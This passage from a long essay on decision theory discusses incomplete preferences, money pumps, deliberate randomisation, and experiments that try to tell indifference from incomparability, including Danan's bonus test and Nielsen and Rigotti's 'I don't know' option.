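Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is uncertainty about future trades, which even a far-sighted agent faces. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether they will later get a chance to have pepperoni. Wentworth thought rules like Caprice rely on the simplicity of small decision trees, in which the agent knows every trade in advance.

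Thornley responded by treating the uncertain path as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that an offer of A+ will follow B, and the agent would accept it, then choosing B amounts to a 50–50 lottery between A+ and B. The agent compares this lottery with A and chooses the one it prefers. If it can't rank them, it may choose either. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal framework for such cases, using decision trees that contain both the agent's choices and events to which the agent assigns probabilities.

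One could object that keeping A is still a mistake. If the offer of A+ comes, the agent would have done better by choosing B. If it doesn't come, the agent would have had B instead of A, which is no worse. But this standard, on which an option wins if it is sometimes better and otherwise unranked, leads to a cycle. Let A− and B− be slightly worse versions of A and B, and suppose that the agent can't rank any version of A against any version of B. A single coin toss decides what each of these four options yields:

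| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

Option 1 beats option 2 by this standard because it is better on heads and the agent can't rank their results on tails. In the same way, option 2 beats option 3 on tails, option 3 beats option 4 on heads, and option 4 beats option 1 on tails. An agent that always followed this standard would have cyclic preferences, which is a worse problem than the one the standard was supposed to fix.

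The case for contracts also depends on being able to trade again. A commenter pointed out that John and David can't take a detour through a state in which one of them is dead, because nobody can trade back from it. Another replied that this means the return trade has a probability of zero, so completing the preferences gains nothing. World states are an extreme case, since without the imaginary dial there might be no second offer.

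### The same pair after different offers

Under Thornley's policy, the button an agent presses for A and B can depend on what it has already turned down.

| Earlier choice | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|
| none | either |
| turned down A+ for B | B |
| turned down B+ for A | A |

The worlds are the same in every row, and the agent never has a ranking of them. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that if A and B are the only options now, and neither is better, nothing about them could make B rationally required after one history and A after another. The paper compares the policy to the sunk cost fallacy. Someone who has half built a canal shouldn't finish it merely because they have already spent money on it, and the agent's chance of A+ is likewise gone by the time it chooses between A and B.

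Thornley's policy differs from the usual fallacy because the past only breaks a deadlock and never makes the agent choose an option worse than another available one. The paper accepts that an agent may use the past in this way but denies that it has to. It concludes that an agent can money-pump itself without being less rational. On this view, even the coin tosser's lost dollar is no argument for completeness. Thornley's policy only has to be permissible to answer the charge that agents with incomplete preferences are bound to be exploitable, since an agent that cares about the dollar can choose to follow the policy.

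History matters for the button test whether or not rationality requires it to. Suppose the experimenter offers A+ or B, then B or A, then A+ or A, and only the final press takes effect. An agent following the policy then always produces an ordering. If it takes B first, it has to take B again over A, which gives B ≻ A+ ≻ A. If it takes A+ first, it can take either B or A in the second offer, and A+ ranks highest whichever it takes.

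The agent's choices can form a cycle if the experimenter offers A or B, then B or A+, and then A+ or A. The agent may take A over B and then B over A+, since neither B nor A+ is worse than anything it has turned down. It then takes A+ over A. If it tosses a coin for each of the first two choices, the probability of this cycle is 1/4, although the agent ends up with A+.

Which button an agent presses can also depend on the offers it expects later. A commenter on *How Not to be Stupid* imagines exchanging ten dollars for horrible torture and then immediately exchanging the torture for twenty dollars. Anyone sure of the second exchange would make the first, but this doesn't mean they prefer torture to ten dollars.

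The original procedure avoids these effects by basing each preference on the button the agent would press if that pair were the only one it ever saw. There are then no earlier refusals for the policy to apply to, so the agent is free to toss one coin between A and B and another between B and A+. With probability 1/4, it takes A over B and B over A+, the same two choices that cost the coin tosser a dollar. Since it also takes A+ over A, the experimenter records a cycle, even though this agent would never trade its way from A+ to A.

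## Reasons to choose at random other than indifference

An agent may press the random button because it can't rank two worlds, but it may also press it when its ranking is clear. In deliberate randomisation, the agent chooses a random draw because it prefers the draw to getting either option for certain. Expected utility theory rules this out, since the average of two utilities is never above the higher one. If an agent does it anyway, its choice is recorded as a tie, even though it may strictly prefer one world to the other.

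### A draw worth more than either world

Let p be the probability that a lottery gives A, with B as the only alternative. Suppose that the agent values the lottery at

8 + 2p + 12p(1 − p).

The first two terms are ordinary expected utility, with A worth 10 and B worth 8. The last term represents a taste for randomising. It is zero when either world is certain and reaches its maximum of 3 when the chances are even.

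| Chance of A | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 10.75 | 12 | 11.75 | 10 |

The agent prefers A to B, but it presses the random button, which is worth 12, so the experimenter records A ∼ B. The agent's favourite lottery would give it a 7/12 chance of A and be worth about 12.08, slightly more than the fair draw.

This agent's ranking of the lotteries is complete and transitive because each lottery has a number, and it satisfies continuity because that number changes smoothly with p. But the ranking violates independence, which requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer A to a fair draw between them. Here the draw is worth 12 and A is worth only 10.

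The taste for randomising has the same effect as a bonus of 3 for pressing the random button, so it also produces false ties between any two worlds whose utilities differ by less than 6. An experimenter can reduce a bonus but can't control an agent's taste for randomising.

### Fairness between two children

It can seem reasonable to give up A for a lottery even when the lottery can't yield anything better than A. In a well-known example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either child, because the toss is fair.

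In a three-button test, this mother would press the random button, and the test would record a tie, which happens to be correct. But suppose the treat is Abigail's favourite, so the mother thinks it slightly better for Abigail to have it. She may still want to toss the coin, in which case the test would wrongly record a tie.

If Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin can argue that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss it again. The agent in the calculation has the same problem, because once the draw is over it has a world worth 10 or 8, and a new draw is worth 12. If each press took away one unit of value, it would keep pressing for new draws. Machina's mother refuses to toss again because Benjamin has already had his chance. Like Thornley's agent, which remembers what it has turned down, she takes the past into account.

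Her answer suggests a way to keep the independence axiom. Suppose it is worth 10 for Abigail to get the treat if her mother simply picks her, but 13 if she wins a fair toss. For Benjamin, the corresponding values are 8 and 11. The toss then has an expected utility of

0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 11 = 12,

so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would choose it. A full description of a world would include the toss, so it is hard to object to treating these as different outcomes. But then the random button doesn't choose between A and B at all. It chooses between two other worlds, in which a fair draw has taken place, and an agent could prefer that draw whichever way it ranked A and B.

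### Hedging, regret and responsibility

Someone might also randomise to hedge against uncertainty. Economists call a choice ambiguous when the person doesn't know the probabilities. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and all the agent knows is that between 40% and 80% are red. Bet A pays $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and bet B pays $10 if it is black. A cautious agent that judges each bet by its worst case gives A a 40% chance of winning and B a 20% chance, so it prefers A. If a coin toss decides between the bets and r is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

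0.5r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5.

This is 50% whatever r is, so the agent prefers the toss to either bet. Full descriptions of two worlds would leave no doubt about the colour of the ball, but an agent that has to work from summaries could have this reason to randomise.

An agent can also hedge when it knows all the facts but is unsure of its own tastes. Suppose the earlier agent, with one utility function for literature and another for food, assigns utilities of (10, 2) to A and (0, 10) to B. The random button then has expected utilities of (5, 6). If the agent judges each option by whichever function gives it the lower number, A is worth 2, B is worth 0 and the random button is worth 5. This rule ranks every pair of options, so the agent has no gap in its preferences. It presses the random button even though it prefers A to B.

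Other people may choose at random to avoid responsibility. The rescuer who can reach only one of two boats may think that one rescue is better but not want to be the person who chose it. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, mention fear of regret as a related motive, since people may feel less responsible for a bad result if they left the decision to chance. They note that in a questionnaire by Dwenger and colleagues, this motive explained the behaviour of only a small group. Most people's answers suggested that they had no clear ranking.

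### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva looked for deliberate randomisation in an earlier experiment, reported in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). In the main experiment, 80 subjects chose between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery gave equal chances of 13, 30, 51 or 81, and the second gave equal chances of 19, 32, 38 or 86. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reanalyses the data.

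In the first part, subjects saw each of ten pairs three times, with other questions in between. About 90% changed their answer on at least one pair. When a pair came up a fourth time, they could also pay to choose by coin flip, and 29% did so at least once. Since an expected-utility maximiser never pays for a random draw, indifference alone doesn't explain these choices.

In the third part of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked each question three times in a row and told subjects in advance that they would. About 71% of subjects still changed their answer at least once. Drifting tastes or new information should give people little reason to change an answer within a few seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that many subjects were randomising on purpose by varying their answers.

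Subjects also took longer over the first of the three questions than over the later ones. Agranov and Ortoleva thought this was because subjects decided how to randomise when they first saw the pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that subjects may instead have become familiar with the lotteries. They also point out that people might make new random errors of judgement each time, even when the questions come one after another. Warning people about repetitions may have made them think the experimenters wanted varied answers. Despite these doubts, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find the third part convincing evidence that some people like to randomise when the option is obvious.

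### Randomising over a range of prices

The 2017 experiment did not show how often people want to randomise. If they want to only when two options are almost exactly equal, the random button will rarely be far wrong. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this in *Ranges of Randomization*. In each of 19 rows, subjects compared the same lottery, an equal chance of $20 or nothing, with a sure payment that rose from $0 to $20 over the rows. They entered a whole number from 0 to 10 to set their chance of getting the lottery. Entering 10 gave them the lottery, 0 gave them the payment, and 5 gave them a 50–50 draw between the two.

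An expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money can be indifferent in at most one row, so they have a reason to enter 0 or 10 in all the others. Of the 148 subjects in the main analysis, 72% entered other numbers in more than one row. On average, these subjects randomised in 9.3 of the 19 rows, for payments from $5.30 to $11.90. The results were similar for two other lists, and only 21% of subjects never randomised over a range in any of the three.

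If we record a tie wherever these people randomised, we get AK's contradiction. A typical subject would be indifferent between the lottery and $6, and between the lottery and $11, but would prefer $11 to $6.

Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that careless answers explain the results. Among subjects who randomised over a range in the $20 list, 85% entered numbers that never rose as the payment increased, so they were shifting their chances towards the money. If they had been making random mistakes near indifference, the mistakes should have become rare as the difference in value between the options grew.

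Afterwards, 92 subjects said that they had used numbers other than 0 or 10, and 76 of them gave reasons, which a research assistant sorted into groups. Most of them, 56 people, wanted to randomise, for example to have "a chance at both options". Another 11 wanted to delegate the decision, and two did it for fun. Only seven mentioned indifference, and one of their answers, "the differences were not large enough", sounds more like a close comparison than a tie. Very few subjects, then, described the random option as a way to report a tie, although people aren't always good at explaining their own choices.

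The wording of the random option may affect how often people choose it. Agranov and Ortoleva mention two earlier studies with similar lists in which people could get a 50–50 draw by choosing "I am not sure what to choose" or "I am indifferent". Those studies found little preference for randomising, perhaps because the labels put people off or because people wanted chances other than 50–50.

### Randomising without a ranking

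The ranges could also come from incomplete preferences. Subjects might know that they prefer the lottery to $3 and $15 to the lottery, but be unable to rank the lottery against amounts in between. They would then randomise to settle a choice they couldn't otherwise make. Agranov and Ortoleva think their results are compatible with both this explanation and complete preferences that violate independence.

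Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate these explanations in choices where the probabilities were unknown. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with having complete preferences that satisfy certainty independence. Certainty independence, a weaker version of the independence axiom, requires only that mixing two options with the same sure thing doesn't change which is better.

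An example shows why certainty independence is useful here. Suppose one ticket wins with an unknown probability between 30% and 70%, and a second ticket wins with a known probability of 40%. An agent that judges by the worst case values the first ticket at 30% and a coin toss between the two at 35%, so it takes the second ticket. Its preferences satisfy certainty independence, and it has no reason to toss a coin unless the known probability is exactly 30%. But an agent that prefers one ticket only when it is better under every possible probability can't rank the two when the known probability is between 30% and 70%, so it might toss a coin anywhere in that range.

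The second experiment in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) was designed to distinguish incomplete preferences from complete preferences that violate certainty independence. About half of the subjects behaved consistently with variational Bewley preferences, a model of incomplete preferences. According to the paper, mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference don't explain the pattern. If people like these pressed the random button because they couldn't compare two options, their choice would be recorded as a tie. The ambiguity of the options could be causing the incomparability.

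### Closeness to indifference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose an explicit random option, but they disagree that people who give different answers to a repeated question usually do so on purpose. On their account, people judge values with some error, and a small error changes the choice only if the values are close. For example, an error of 2 in B's favour reverses the choice if A is worth 1 more than B, but not if A is worth 5 more.

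Agranov and Ortoleva argued in 2017 that differences in expected utility did little to predict inconsistency. They divided most of their pairs into hard ones, with no obvious winner, and easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that this division already measures how close the two lotteries are. Their average payoffs differed by at most $7.25 in the hard pairs and by at least $15 in the easy ones. Once a statistical analysis includes the labels "hard" and "easy", the difference in utility can explain little more. Almost all the inconsistency came from the hard pairs, and in the third part of the experiment all of it did.

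Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments. In the first, 103 students in Zurich chose four times between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs, most of them of intermediate difficulty. The subjects gave mixed answers in 19% of cases, and more often when the estimated utilities were close. Later, for each pair, they chose an urn with four balls, and a ball drawn from it decided which lottery they got. They could choose how many of the balls stood for each lottery, so they could match the proportions of their earlier choices exactly. They chose a mixed urn 945 times, or in 25% of cases.

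If the earlier inconsistency had been deliberate, the urns should have matched it, but they did in only 15% of the 945 cases. An exact match is a strict test, because someone who wants a 50% chance and tosses a mental coin each time will choose each lottery twice in only 37.5% of sets of four choices. Someone who wants a 75% chance will choose that lottery exactly three times in 42% of sets. Given the urns that people chose, independent mental draws would have produced a match about 40% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, so even allowing for chance, the subjects' earlier choices weren't an attempt to produce the mixtures they later asked for.

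The second experiment offered 225 people a free coin toss and halved all the prizes in half of the questions, which should make the options closer in value. People chose the coin toss in 4.7% of the questions with full prizes and 5.5% of those with halved prizes. This small increase is in the predicted direction and suggests that closeness in value affects deliberate requests for a random draw as well as inconsistent answers.

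In the third experiment, 221 people chose repeatedly between the lotteries in seven pairs from the 2017 experiment, sometimes with a coin toss available. They chose the toss 11.9% of the time when it was free, 5.9% when it cost 10p, and about 3.8% when it cost 30p or 50p. Most people (165) never paid for a toss. When the coin wasn't available, they gave mixed answers to 32% of the repeated questions. Afterwards, 31 people said they hadn't tried to be consistent. Ten of these described hedging, and 12 had changed their minds.

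I think this is strong evidence that most inconsistency isn't deliberate, which is mainly a problem for the frequency reading of the buttons. It is much weaker support for the random button. If people press it when two options are close, many of the recorded ties will still be false, and the record will have the same intransitive pattern that a bonus produces. Errors in judging values can't fully explain the wide ranges in the price lists, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that imprecise preferences could account for them.

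### How many of the ties could be false

These experiments allow only rough estimates of how often a random choice reflects a true tie, because none of them measured this directly. In the Zurich experiment, subjects chose an urn with an even split 337 times. This is the closest equivalent to pressing the random button. The table compares their earlier choices between the same two lotteries with what fair coin tosses would have produced.

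| Times out of four they chose the lottery with the higher average payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 28 | 49 | 45 | 62 | 153 |
| Expected from coin tosses | 21 | 84 | 126 | 84 | 21 |

In 181 of the 337 cases (54%), the subject had chosen the same lottery all four times, which would happen only 12.5% of the time if they were choosing by coin toss. Some of these people may have been indifferent and had a fixed habit for breaking ties, as Slovic's students might have had. So although we could easily be misreading 54% of the even draws, the true share of false ties might be lower. It might also be higher, since people who chose one lottery three times out of four may have preferred it too.

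The price lists give a lower limit on the share of even draws that weren't true ties, and this limit doesn't depend on habits. Across the three lists, 55, 57 and 42 subjects asked for an exact 50–50 draw in more than one row, about 750 rows in total. A person with a fixed ranking can have only one tie per list, so at most 154 of these rows were ties and about 600 weren't. At most 162 other even draws could have come from people who asked for only one in a list. Even if all of those were true ties, about 65% of all the even draws were not. This figure depends on the design, because a list of rising payments contains very few true ties. It also counts incomparable options as false ties, since the subjects didn't rank them as equal.

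The third experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gives a lower estimate. About 143 of its 392 coin tosses (36%), calculated from the reported percentages, were for pairs with a clear winner. About 46 of these were choices between 103 for certain and 98 for certain. Many of them were probably careless, but a careless press also records a false tie.

The data therefore suggest that between a third and two thirds of random-button presses could be misread as ties, at least when people choose between sums of money and lotteries. People asked for an even draw in only about 9% of cases in the Zurich experiment, and in a similar share of rows in the price lists. If about half of those draws were false ties, they would affect around 5% of all pairs. A record of ten worlds has 45 pairs, so it would contain about two false ties. If the two worlds in a false tie are next to each other in the agent's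 ranking, the record is still an ordering, though a wrong one. If the agent strictly ranks a third world between them, and the record shows this correctly, transitivity fails.

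## Tests that tell indifference from incomparability

An agent might choose a fair draw between two worlds because it ranks them equally, because it can't rank them, or because it likes fair draws. To tell indifference from incomparability, an experimenter has to make a change that affects the two differently, such as a sweetening, which slightly improves one of the worlds. As in the small-improvement argument, adding a dollar to either of AK's worlds would settle the choice if AK ranked them equally, but not if AK had no ranking of them.

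### A bonus for one of the two worlds

Savage suggested in 1954 that small bonuses could reveal indifference, and Danan later turned the suggestion into a theorem. Suppose an agent takes A over B. Without adding a third button, the experimenter adds a little money to B and repeats the offer. An agent that ranks A and B as equal will now take B, however small the bonus, while one that strictly prefers A will still take A if the bonus is small enough.

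For example, let A be worth 7.5 and B be worth 7. A bonus of 1 raises B to 8, so the agent switches. A bonus of 0.4 raises B only to 7.4, so the agent stays with A. A single switch therefore doesn't prove that two worlds tie. They tie only if the agent keeps switching as the bonus shrinks towards zero.

With a bonus of e on B, the agent switches to B when b + e > a, that is, when a − b < e. With the same bonus on the random button, every agent whose utilities differed by less than 2e pressed it, so Savage's test is twice as precise. The test also works if a dollar is worth more in one world than in the other, because the agent only has to prefer more money to less within each world.

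### Danan's theorem

Danan's theorem is about inferring what an agent likes from what it selects. It keeps the two assumptions from Danan's account of indifferent selection, that the agent selects an option it likes strictly more than the other and that its likings are complete. It adds two more:

- If the agent likes A at least as much as B, it likes A with any bonus strictly more than B. This is a form of nonsatiation, the condition that every option has slightly better ones nearby.
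- If the agent likes A with a bonus at least as much as B for every bonus, however small, it likes A itself at least as much as B. This is a form of continuity, but not the continuity axiom for lotteries.

Under these assumptions, the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it would choose A plus a bonus over B, no matter how small the bonus is.

If the agent likes A at least as much as B, then by nonsatiation it likes A with any bonus strictly more than B, so it selects A with the bonus. Conversely, suppose the agent selects A with a bonus over B, whatever the bonus. Then it never likes B strictly more than A with the bonus, because otherwise it would have selected B. By completeness, it likes A with the bonus at least as much as B. Since this is true for every bonus, continuity implies that it likes A itself at least as much as B.

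Running the test in both directions therefore identifies the whole ranking, including the ties. Danan mentions quality and time as alternatives to money for the bonus, and any good the experimenter can add in arbitrarily small amounts would work.

The theorem settles the case of an agent that always takes the bundle with the larger total quantity and, when the totals are equal, the one with more of the first good. Offered three units of the first good and one of the second, or two of each, it takes the first bundle. But if the other bundle gains any amount of the second good, however small, its total becomes larger and the agent takes it instead, so the two original bundles tie. The agent cares only about the total and uses the first good to break ties. If it also cared about the first good for its own sake, its preferences would violate continuity. If it were indifferent between all bundles,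 no addition could improve any of them.

Danan doesn't assume that the agent's selections are transitive. In a variation on the example, the agent takes (2, 0) over (1, 1), (1, 1) over (0, 2), and (0, 2) over (2, 0), so the button record contains a cycle. But all three bundles have a total of 2, so adding a little to the rejected bundle reverses each choice, and all three pairs are ties under the test. The test can therefore remove cycles that arise only because an indifferent agent broke its ties inconsistently.

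No real bonus is infinitely small, and Danan notes that experimenters seldom use Savage's method. He still recommends using a small bonus to check other results. If people's choices seem to violate an axiom, the experimenter can test whether the violation persists when the rejected options are made slightly better. An experimenter who found a cycle among world states could do the same by adding a cent to the rejected option in each pair.

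### What the bonus shows about an undecided agent

The theorem assumes the agent has a complete ranking. The table shows what happens without this assumption. In the last two rows, the agent can't rank A against B and chooses either by tossing a coin or by a habit of taking A.

| Agent | A or B | A with bonus, or B | A, or B with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| strictly prefers A | A | A | A |
| ranks A and B as equal | either | A | B |
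| has no ranking, tosses a coin | either | either | either |
| has no ranking, always takes A | A | A | A |

An experimenter can identify the coin tosser by repeating the offers. If the experimenter makes each of the two bonus offers only once, the coin tosser has a 1/4 chance of taking both bonuses, as an agent with a tie would. It has a 1/2 chance of taking only one, which makes it look as though it strictly prefers one world. It has a 1/4 chance of turning down both, which no agent that meets Danan's conditions would do. If the experimenter makes each offer five times, the chance that the coin tosser always takes the bonus falls to 1 in 1,024.

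People who are indifferent between two options might also give mixed answers when one option comes with a small bonus, because they make mistakes when options are close in value. A larger bonus helps to distinguish this from incomparability. Mistakes should become rare as the bonus grows, but an agent with two utilities that values A at (10, 0) and B at (0, 10) can't rank them until the bonus adds 10 to both utilities of one option, so it may keep choosing at random until then.

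The agent with a habit is a much harder case, because its answers are identical to those of an agent that strictly prefers A. Making the bonus smaller or larger doesn't help, since an agent that prefers A by 10 also switches to B at a bonus of about 10. The proof fails at the step that uses completeness. Without completeness, the fact that the agent doesn't like B more than A doesn't imply that it likes A at least as much as B. Anyone who applies the theorem anyway will record a strict preference that doesn't exist.

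If an undecided agent habitually keeps what it has, as in Mandler's rule, the experimenter can test for this by changing which option it starts with. The agent will then need a bonus of 10 to give up A for B and also to give up B for A. An agent that prefers A by 10 needs the bonus only to give up A, and an indifferent agent will switch in either direction for a cent. But a person who finds swapping a nuisance may also demand a bonus in both directions, and changing the starting option won't reveal a habit of choosing alphabetically.

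### Choices from larger menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?*, use choices from larger menus to tell indifference from incomparability. They suppose that an observer can see every option an agent would accept from a menu, not just the one it ends up with. If the agent is indifferent between two options on a menu and would accept one, it would also accept the other. This needn't hold for incomparable options, because the agent may prefer a third option on the menu to only one of them.

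With AK's worlds, the acceptable options are:

| Menu | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| A, B | A and B |
| A+, B | A+ and B |
| A, A+ | A+ |
| A, A+, B | A+ and B |

AK would accept either A or B when they are the only options. When A+ is also available, AK would still accept B but not A, so AK is not indifferent between A and B.

These choices violate the Weak Axiom, because AK accepts A when B is available but later accepts B and rejects A. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker condition. An agent may reject an option only if it accepts another option from the same menu that rules out the rejected one, meaning that the agent never accepts the rejected option when the other is available. In the menu of three worlds, A+ rules out A. Agents that satisfy this condition choose as if they had a ranking, which may be incomplete, and avoided every option ranked below another on the menu.

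The method needs a third option that separates the two incomparable worlds, or they will look tied. It also relies on transitivity, because someone who allows intransitive ties can explain the same choices without any gaps in the ordering, as with Anita's three colleges. To apply the method to the button test, the experimenter would remove the random button, offer panels of three or more worlds, and let the agent mark every button it would be willing to press.

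In the gift-card experiment, Gerasimou collected data much like this from 50 menus of two, three or four options. At the end, one menu counted for payment. Subjects who had selected some but not all of its options made a final choice. They kept their full cash allowance if they chose something they had selected before, and otherwise lost part of it.

Gerasimou measured consistency by counting how many of each subject's 50 choices he would have to discard for the rest to fit a complete ranking, with ties allowed. The average was just under 11, and 100 of the 138 subjects required 15 or fewer. Simulated subjects who chose at random always required at least 25. Among those 100 real subjects, 83% had a best-fitting ranking with at least one tie, and the average number of ties was more than three.

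Some of these ties could be gaps in the subjects' preferences, since an undecided subject might also select several options. The payment rule gave subjects another reason to select more than one. Someone who selected two options out of three could choose between them later without penalty, but someone who selected both options from a pair received one at random. Subjects selected exactly two options from 47% of the three-option menus and from only 16% of the two-option menus. We would expect some difference, because three options contain more pairs that could tie, but the results are also consistent with people postponing hard decisions. Subjects took about 7.6 seconds to select both options from a pair and about 5.8 seconds to select one, but the extra time could reflect either a harder decision or just an extra click.

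Bouacida's design pays a one-cent bonus for selecting more tasks. A subject with a tie should always take the bonus, but a subject with a gap need not. Suppose two options are worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) on a subject's two utility functions. A fair draw between them plus a bonus of 1 on each function is worth (6, 6), which is still incomparable with either option. So a subject who declines the bonus could have a gap or a strict preference, but not a tie. A subject who takes it could have a tie, a gap or a slight preference. Gerasimou also points out that Bouacida's design has no penalty for inconsistent choices.

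Most experiments record a single choice from each menu, so the observer doesn't know what else the person would have accepted. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) propose a way to test for incomplete preferences with such partial data, and use it to compare the complete and incomplete models in three existing experiments.

### Paying to decide later

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither because he couldn't choose between them. He would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used this kind of behaviour to look for incomplete preferences. In their experiments, the equivalent of the third button was "I'm not choosing now", and pressing it could cost money.

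Two experiments at the University of St Andrews used five headsets of similar price but different features. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could defer. Afterwards, the computer picked one menu for each subject, who then had to make a final choice from it. One in four subjects won the headset they chose.

Winners in the second experiment started with £8. They lost £6 if their final choice differed from an earlier one and 50p if they had deferred. An indifferent subject has no reason to risk the 50p, because she can pick either headset and stick with it. Deferral therefore distinguishes indifference from incomparability better than a free random draw does.

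But a subject with a complete ranking may defer if she thinks her ranking might change. Suppose she will want to switch headsets later with probability q, even at a cost of £6. If she wins, choosing now will cost her £6 × q on average, and deferring will cost her £0.50. Deferring is cheaper whenever q is above 1/12, or about 8%. In the first experiment, switching cost £4 and deferring cost £1, so q would have to be above 25%. Subjects in that experiment could also try the headsets before their final choice, so deferring gave them information. Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed this opportunity in the second experiment.

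*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports that 35% of the subjects who could defer did so. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that choices were generally more consistent in the group that could defer than in the group that couldn't. A model with incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most subjects who deferred better than a model with complete ones. In the incomplete-preference model, people choose when one option on the menu is best and defer when none is. Subjects who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, and indecisive subjects in the group that couldn't defer were more likely to make inconsistent choices.

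These results support the idea that forcing people to choose produces some of their inconsistency. But skipping the hardest menus would make people look more consistent whether they couldn't compare the options or just found them close in value. Some evidence also suggested that the difference between the groups shrank during the experiment, as subjects who had to choose worked out what they liked.

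In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer used deferral to find the range of sure payments that people might treat as equivalent to a lottery. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) argue in *Difficult Decisions* that experiments of this kind leave many other explanations open, because subjects decide at two times. Subjects may have unstable preferences, value flexibility, enjoy randomising, or find that learning what they want takes effort.

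A deferral test can also miss gaps in an agent's preferences. Someone who thinks reflection might uncover a ranking has reason to give something up for more time. But someone who is certain that no amount of thought will rank the pyramids against the giant panda has little reason to press a button marked "later", except to avoid the discomfort of choosing now.

### A button for "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti gave people four possible answers about a pair of gambles: the first ranks higher, the second ranks higher, they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. These match the four cases in the definition of weak preference. If the button test offered the same answers, its third button would become two, one for indifference and one for incomparability.

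It is hard to decide what to give someone who answers "I don't know". If they got a random draw, people who like randomising would choose that answer. Nielsen and Rigotti instead paid each subject with one of two gambles that the subject never saw during the experiment. An algorithm chose the gamble by predicting the subject's preference from their other answers. It ignored every comparison marked "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to answer when they knew their preference, and could leave out a comparison that might mislead the algorithm.

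The main experiment had 639 participants, recruited online. Each gamble paid one amount if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it wasn't. Participants compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, once with all four answers available and once with only the two strict rankings, for 100 comparisons. In the forced version, payment could depend directly on the gamble they chose. One in ten participants received a bonus, which averaged $12.10.

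Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but those who did gave that answer in an average of only 3.3 out of 50 comparisons. Across all participants, about 3% of comparisons were gaps and 4.5% were ties. If any small bonus breaks indifference, then indifference between different gambles should be much rarer than 4.5%, so some of the reported ties may have been close calls.

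People seemed to understand the difference between the two answers. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also reported gaps between gambles whose payments were more dissimilar than those of the gambles they called ties. This suggests people find large trade-offs harder than small ones, although two gambles can have very different payments and still be close in value.

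Another 200 people made comparisons in which x and y stood for unknown amounts between $0 and $20. In each pair below, the first amount is the payment if the word isn't a verb, and the second is the payment if it is.

| Comparison | Strict preference | Tie | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) and ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |

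Missing information didn't lead people to answer "I don't know" when it made no difference to the comparison. In the last row, though, about half called the gambles equal and over a third said they didn't know. Everyone had the same information, and nothing in it favoured x or y. Some people may have treated the unknown amounts as equally good while others couldn't compare them, or people may just have used the words differently.

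AK's difficulty is in valuing two worlds, not in judging how likely they are. Nielsen and Rigotti tried to separate these two kinds of uncertainty by asking people how sure they were of the chance that a word would be a verb. Among those who were unsure, 43% reported at least one gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. In a version with known probabilities, 37% did. Most gaps therefore seem to come from people's uncertainty about what they want, even when the options are only sums of money.

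Forcing people to choose made their answers less consistent. When they had to give a strict ranking, 4.0% of their choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences they gave when all four answers were available. Including violations that involve ties raises the second figure to 3.3%, so the difference is fairly small but still statistically significant.

In Nielsen and Rigotti's data, 29% of the transitivity violations in forced choices involved a comparison that the participant had marked as indifference or incomparability, as did 22% of the transitive cases. They attribute a large part of the violations to these comparisons on the basis of the 29%. The difference between the two rates suggests that the comparisons cause some of the violations, but fewer than 29%.

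When forced to choose, participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported with all four answers available. The gambles with the most reversals tended to be the ones that other people said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8 for both reference gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that some reversals come from gaps in preferences that people don't know they have. If every reversal counts as such a gap, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that changing tastes and mistakes could also produce reversals.

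The payment rule leaves some doubt about whether subjects answered truthfully. Halevy and colleagues object that truthful answers aren't always in a subject's interest, and that someone who strictly prefers a random draw has no way to convey this to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti can't rule out attempts at manipulation, but 86% of the strict preferences people reported matched their choices between the same gambles under the ordinary payment rule. Two very different algorithms also produced similar results.

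### Bets on which shape is larger

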